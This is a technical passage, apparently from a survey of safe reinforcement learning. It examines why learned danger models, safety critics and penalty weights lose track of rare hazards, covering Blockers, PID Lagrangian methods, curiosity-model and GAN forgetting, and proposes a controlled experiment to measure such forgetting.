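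Later work on robot arms retrains the classifier in rounds, as Saunders and colleagues had suggested. In *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023) trained a failure classifier on the moments just before a human took control. A person watched the robot throughout the first round. In later rounds, the robot asked for a human only when the classifier predicted a failure or the situation looked unfamiliar. After each round, the researchers retrained the classifier on the data from all rounds so far, which kept old cases in the training data. They also sampled its classes in balanced proportions, so that dangerous examples would not make up a shrinking share of training.

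The combined success rate of robot and human rose between the second and third rounds on all four tasks, for example from 83.5% to 92.5% on packing coffee pods. But Liu, Dass and colleagues did not test whether the classifier still recognised failures from the first round. Their design also has a weakness that adding old data does not fix, because after the first round the human watches only when the monitor raises an alert. The human labels failures only while watching, so a failure that the monitor misses gets no failure label.

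As robots improve, people intervene less often, so there are fewer new labels. *ARMADA* (2025), which detects failures during use and shares control with people, reports that human interventions fell by 23.3 percentage points after two rounds of retraining. An earlier system, Sirius, reduced them by 8.8 points.

Recent systems automate the interventions themselves. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a module that detects when a robot arm has stopped making progress and steers it back to a promising state. The module cut human control from 34.3% of steps to 14.6%. It targets wasted effort rather than danger, and it was trained before the robot's own learning began.

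Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, argue that such a fixed module becomes mismatched to the robot as the robot improves. Their replacement keeps learning when to help. Because constant help would hide what the robot can do alone, the system regularly makes it work unassisted for a while. Humans controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54% in a system where people provided all the help.

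The unassisted periods provide data on situations that a successful helper would prevent. For a danger model, the equivalent would be to let the robot approach the ledge with the Blocker switched off, which is acceptable only in a simulator or with a person ready to stop the robot.

### How good the labels are

A Blocker can only be as good as the decisions it copies. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots on three tasks, and the human's action had a higher value for completing the task than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Overseers may be more reliable about obvious dangers than about the best way to grip an object, but the Road Runner labels also contained enough mistakes to matter.

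Some recent work applies the idea to AI agents built on language models. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) trained language models on 400 records of people working alongside a web-browsing agent. The trained models predicted users' interventions 61% to 63% better than versions without this training. Those interventions depended partly on each user's style, which ranged from hands-off supervision to full takeover, so the lack of an intervention is weak evidence that an action was safe. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) replaced the human overseer with a rule-based program. Human annotators agreed with the program's verdicts, but the paper leaves the use of real intervention records to later work.

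The labels in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026), a study of coding agents, depend on whether stepping in would help the agent finish its task, including whether it could recover by itself. The right label for the same mistake can therefore change as the agent improves, so old labels, unlike those in HIRL, would need checking before a retrained model could safely rely on them.

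## Telling forgetting apart from other reasons why avoided behaviour returns

A robot may walk off a ledge it had learned to avoid because its danger model has forgotten the ledge during continued training. It can also walk off while the danger model works perfectly, for example if the penalty for predicted danger has dropped to zero. A store of past failures helps in the first case but not in the second.

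### A strict definition

A danger model has forgotten a case if an earlier version recognised it as dangerous, the model has since trained further, and the current version no longer recognises it even though it is still dangerous. If the labels depend on the robot's skill and the robot now turns reliably at tile 8, a lower danger rating for that tile is correct.

*An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) defines forgetting similarly for ordinary classifiers. A forgetting event happens when a network classifies an example correctly after one update and wrongly after the next. An example that the network never learned cannot be forgotten, but the paper does not count it as "unforgettable".

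Single flips are weak evidence, though. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) points out that they also occur within a single training run on a fixed dataset, and have little in common with the loss of an old task during training on a new one. If a danger state's rating moves from 0.51 to 0.49, it crosses a threshold of 0.5, and it may cross back at the next update. The forgetting that matters here affects many old dangers and persists until new examples arrive.

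A fixed threshold can also make a model seem to have forgotten a danger, because a shrinking share of dangerous examples in its training data can lower all its danger ratings without changing their order. Researchers can detect this by recording both recall (the share of old dangers the model still flags) and how often the model rates an old danger above a safe state. If only recall drops, lowering the threshold fixes the problem.

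### A penalty weight that falls while the agent is safe

Agents with a cost limit often weigh cost against reward using a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight $\lambda$ that the algorithm adjusts during training. The agent maximises $J - \lambda J_C$, where $J$ is its expected return and $J_C$ its expected cost per episode. After each policy update, the algorithm changes the weight:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + K_I\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

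Here $d$ is the cost limit and $K_I$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned weight on cost, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and can fall once the agent is safely below it.

If the limit is 25 and $K_I$ is 0.01, a clumsy agent with a cost of 75 per episode raises the weight by 0.5 at each update. Once the agent has become careful and its cost is 5, the weight falls by 0.2 per update, so a weight of 2 reaches zero after ten updates. The agent then maximises reward alone and drifts back to the hazard. Its cost critic may have rated the hazard correctly throughout, but the algorithm multiplies that rating by the weight, which is now zero.

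With a limit of zero, this rule can never lower the weight, because the cost is never below the limit. Likewise, the fear factor in intrinsic fear rises to full strength and stays there.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to the rule that updates the weight. The weight is a running total of past excess cost, which engineers call integral control. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has come back down to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Because the weight is then too high, the cost drops well below the limit, and the weight starts to fall.

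A simplified policy with one adjustable number $x$ makes the cycle visible. Let $f$ be the loss from low reward and $g$ the cost above the limit. If $x$ follows the gradient and $\lambda$ grows at the rate $\alpha g$, the two equations combine into

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\,g\,g' = 0, \qquad A = f'' + \lambda g''$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls $x$ back towards the limit, and $A$ acts as friction. With little friction, $x$ swings back and forth across the limit. If the multiplier also responds to the current excess cost with strength $\beta$, the friction becomes $A + \beta (g')^2$. The added term is never negative, so it can only damp the swings.

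Stooke and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,(J_C - d) + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

The term $I$ is the running total of excess cost, and the algorithm never lets this total drop below zero. The term $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. With $K_P = 1$ and $K_I = 0.01$, one of their settings, if the cost jumps from 5 to 45 and the limit is 25, the integral part adds 0.2 to the weight and the proportional part adds 20.

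The proportional part also lowers the weight as soon as the cost is below the limit, so the controller does not keep the penalty on through a safe period. It brings the penalty back quickly when the cost starts to rise.

Stooke and colleagues tested the controller in Safety Gym, where simulated robots move towards goals among hazards. With the old rule, the cost oscillated or overshot the limit in most of the environments. Proportional control damped most of the oscillation and overshoot while the reward stayed high. A large $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillations, but the weight then swung between extremes and the agents earned less reward.

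*Saute RL* (2022), however, reported no significant difference between the PID method and a standard Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. In a simulated car task, the PID agent had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher cost at the 99th percentile (83 against 64). *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller to reduce the oscillation further, and treats both methods as special cases of it.

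A falling multiplier can look like forgetting when an agent trains a single critic on reward minus weighted cost. When the weight falls, that critic's value for the ledge rises, and a designer who looked only at the critic would conclude that it had forgotten the danger. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because the weight can change quickly. The effect of growing rewards can also look like forgetting. If an agent's rewards grow tenfold as it improves, a constant penalty weight has a tenth of its former influence, so even a fixed fear factor can become too weak.

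Newer designs use a neural network to compute a separate multiplier for each state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that such a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it can over-penalise safe areas near hazards. The network is itself close to being a danger model. Its output for the ledge could fall because the agent has been safe there or because training on other states has overwritten what it learned about the ledge, and a log of its outputs would look the same in both cases.

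### Other causes and how to test for them

The danger model may never have learned to rate the case as dangerous, as probably happened with the Road Runner deaths in the top corner of the screen. The case's rating will then be low in every saved copy of the model.

A cost critic can also be biased low, as Gao and colleagues found. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that SAC-Lag, which adds a multiplier to the replay-based agent SAC, severely underestimated cost and complied poorly with the cost limit. The paper's remedy is to replace the cost estimate with an upper confidence bound, which is deliberately high where the critic is uncertain.

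To measure the bias, the designer has to run the current policy from the state in question, preferably in a simulator, and add up the costs that follow. Costs recorded when the agent was less skilled are the wrong comparison, because the correct cost depends on what the current policy does.

Random exploration causes accidents even when learning has not failed. If the robot has two actions and picks one at random 1% of the time, 1,000 visits to tile 9 will produce about five steps over the edge. Doubling the exploration rate doubles that number. The Pong learning-rate test separated the effects of exploration from those of continued learning.

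Finally, the policy can forget while the danger model stays correct. The Pong agent kept proposing catastrophic actions, which a fixed Blocker still recognised. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, agents with a cost limit, including PID agents, also forgot across changing tasks, but their scores cannot be used to tell whether the policy, the cost critic or both forgot.

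| Cause | Signature | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The danger model has forgotten | Ratings of old dangers were high and fall after the agent stops visiting them | Rate a fixed archive of old dangers with saved copies of the model |
| The danger model never recognised the case | Ratings are low in every saved copy | Run the same archive test, including the earliest copies |
| The penalty weight has fallen | Ratings hold steady, and the weight is low before accidents return | Log the weight, then repeat the run with the weight fixed at its peak |
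| The cost critic is biased low | Estimates are too low even for places the agent visits often | Compare estimates with the costs the current policy incurs |
| The agent explores at random | Accidents occur at a steady rate that follows the exploration rate | Freeze the networks and remove the randomness |
| The policy has forgotten | The agent chooses actions that the danger model rates as dangerous | Rate the actions it chose just before each accident |

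Several of these causes can act together. To find out how much the danger model contributes, the designer can restore an earlier copy of it and leave everything else unchanged. If the accidents stop, the newer copy was at fault. The effect is immediate with a Blocker, but with a penalty the agent first has to relearn from the corrected ratings, so the designer should compare it with a second agent that keeps the newer copy.

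### Curiosity models that lose familiar places

Both Xu and colleagues and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* give forgetting as a reason for their split buffers, but neither measures it. More direct evidence comes from other models trained alongside an agent.

A curiosity model rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar places. Random network distillation (RND), a common version, trains one network to predict the output of another, whose random weights never change. The prediction error is large for new images and shrinks with training, so it serves as a reward for novelty. If the error for a familiar image grows, the predictor has forgotten some of what it learned. Shifting labels can't be the reason, because the correct output for each image stays the same.

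Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, tested this on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each with its own random pattern of 32 numbers. An agent started in the centre, moved at random for a million steps in total and could not step back onto the starting square. RND trained on each observation once, as it came. Hwang and colleagues followed its error for the starting square under three schedules:

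- With episodes of 200 steps, the agent saw the starting square 5,000 times, and the error kept falling.
- With episodes that grew by 10 steps each time, the agent saw the square only about 450 times, at ever longer intervals, and the error rose.
- With a single episode that never restarted, the agent saw the square once, and the error rose.

The growing episodes most closely resemble the case of a danger model whose agent becomes careful. The predictor trained on the starting square often at first and then less and less often. The policy was random throughout, so no change in the agent's skill or preferences can explain the result. The single long episode is weaker evidence, because the predictor probably learned very little from one update and so had little to forget.

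They saw the same effect in the Atari game Jamesbond, where the agent only moves forward. Every episode opens with the same image, yet RND's reward for that image rose throughout training. They also recorded one episode by an agent that had trained for 20 million frames, then used copies of RND from 20, 60 and 100 million frames to compute rewards for the moments just before the agent's death. The rewards fell from the first copy to the second, then rose with the third. The drop shows that the model had learned these scenes, so the later rise fits the strict definition of forgetting. Hwang and colleagues suggest that by then the agent was spending more time in a later part of the game, set at sea with a different background and new enemies.

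A small loss of memory can greatly change an agent's behaviour. In a maze of six rooms, Hwang and colleagues replaced RND with simple visit counts and made the counts fade at every training iteration. Agents with permanent counts reached an average reward of 0.6. Agents whose counts faded by 0.05% per iteration did worse, and those with 0.1% fading received almost no reward. At 0.1%, a count loses half its value in about 700 iterations.

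The remedy stores separate curiosity models for different parts of the game and retrieves the right one when the agent returns. In Jamesbond, its reward for the opening image stayed almost level after an early rise, and the agent scored 13,073 points, compared with 2,946 with plain RND. The method did better than RND in eight of 16 games and worse in Montezuma's Revenge. The Atari experiments used three runs per method.

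Forgetting has the opposite effect on the agent's feelings towards a place, so to speak, in a danger model.

A danger model that forgets a place lowers the penalty for visiting it, and then retrains on accidents. Forgetting does little harm in a curiosity model, because it raises the reward for visiting the place and the new visits retrain the model.

### Discriminators that lose earlier fakes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes fake images, and the discriminator, a classifier, learns to tell them from real ones. As the generator shifts its output towards whatever the discriminator rates as real, its old fakes disappear from the discriminator's training data, much as falls disappear from a danger model's data once a robot avoids the ledge. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (2018) describes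 the resulting loop, in which the generator can return to fakes the discriminator once recognised but has since forgotten.

*Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs* (Thanh-Tung and Tran, 2018) shows the loop in a small example. The real data were points in eight clusters around a circle. At iteration 3,000 the fakes were all in one small region, and the discriminator scored them below real points on the far side of the circle. By iteration 3,500 the generator was producing fakes elsewhere, and the discriminator classified the old fakes as real. The fakes kept circling indefinitely. The paper reports similar behaviour with images of handwritten digits.

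This is the most direct evidence that a classifier can forget what another learner has stopped producing. Fakes never became rare in this experiment, because the generator supplied new ones at every step. The discriminator forgot the old fakes because new ones replaced them. A danger model that takes half of every batch from failures could forget old dangers in the same way if its store of failures keeps only the latest kind.

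The comparison is limited because a generator trains specifically to fool the discriminator and reacts to it at every step, while an agent mostly follows its reward and may never look for the danger model's weak points. Thanh-Tung and Tran also prevented the forgetting without storing old fakes, for example by penalising steep changes in the discriminator's output. The walking robot's critic has a penalty of this type, so if it remembers old falls, its unsafe buffer may not be the only reason.

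Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss*, measured what a discriminator retains over a much longer run. Every 100,000 iterations, they trained a simple classifier on the discriminator's internal features to identify the objects in photographs. The classifier's accuracy rose for 500,000 iterations and then fell. When they also trained the discriminator to predict how far an image had been rotated, a task that stays the same throughout training, accuracy did not decline.

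These features are distinct from the discriminator's outputs, and losing them is not necessarily an error. Chen and colleagues note that against a perfect generator, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image and needs no features. A danger model behind a perfect shield likewise needs no features.

### A safety critic without the relevant data

The safety critic for the bag-handling robot in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* lacked relevant training data, so its failures were not caused by forgetting. In one test, the researchers gave the arm an unsafe sequence of movements that always spilled sweets from an open bag when no safety filter was used. With a filter based on a critic trained only on the safety policy's behaviour, the arm moved erratically and still spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. A critic that took half of its training data from a policy attempting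 the task did better.

In an archive test, every saved copy of the weaker critic would give low or unreliable ratings. A permanent store would not have helped it, because the store could only keep what the safety policy supplied. Generating the extra data spilled no sweets, since the critic trained inside a learned model of the robot and its surroundings.

### An experiment that would settle the question

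A direct test would train several danger models on the same recorded experience and check which dangers each one still detects. The recording should come from a single agent that often runs into danger at first and later learns to avoid it. Pong suits this test because its labels never change. A fixed Blocker can keep the agent out of danger without affecting the models being tested.

The danger models would be identical except for where their training examples come from:

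1. a trailing window of the last million steps
2. all steps so far, sampled evenly
3. a balanced store that keeps every danger and supplies half of each batch

Each model trains on the recording in order, with the same batch size and number of updates. In live training, each model would change the agent's behaviour and therefore its own data. A model that forgot the danger would soon receive data from new accidents and relearn it. With a recording, the policy, its random actions and any penalty weight are the same for all three models, so they cannot explain a difference between the models.

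Before training starts, the experimenter sets aside a fifth of the early dangers as an archive. The archive should contain whole episodes, because neighbouring moments of one episode are nearly identical. It also needs safe states that look similar to the dangers, since a model that flags everything has perfect recall. Each model rates the whole archive at regular intervals.

Suppose the recording has one million steps at the early Pong rate of one danger in 166, followed by nine million at the late rate of one in 100,000. The archive would hold about 1,200 dangers. By step two million, the window would have lost all the early dangers and would contain about 10. If the recall of the model trained on the window then fell while the other two models kept theirs, the loss of old examples would be the cause. If the model that samples all steps also declined, the shrinking share of dangers would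 matter even with none deleted. A drop in all three would suggest unstable training. If no model's recall dropped, this kind of experience would not make a danger model forget, and the second model would need a much longer recording for a fair test.

A single score can summarise the result if the recording contains several kinds of danger in turn. Backward transfer, which Hwang and colleagues describe, averages the change in performance on each earlier task:

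$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(\xi_{T,i} - \xi_{i,i}\big)$$

Here $\xi_{j,i}$ would be the recall on danger $i$ after training on stage $j$, and $T$ is the number of stages. If recall on falls off the end of the platform drops from 0.95 to 0.60, and recall on falls off the side drops from 0.95 to 0.90, the score after a third stage is −0.20. A danger with a recall of 0.10 at both times contributes zero, so a danger the model never learned does not count as forgotten.

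The recorded version cannot show that forgetting causes accidents. To test that, the experimenter would have to connect the models to live agents, check that recall drops before the accidents return, and then restore an earlier copy of the danger model.

No published study appears to have run this experiment. The Lipton and Saunders teams counted what their agents did or attempted, and the tests of the walking robot's critic compared predictors after training had ended. Hwang and colleagues ran the most similar test, using saved copies on the recorded Jamesbond episode, but it covered only one episode and used a model of novelty rather than danger.
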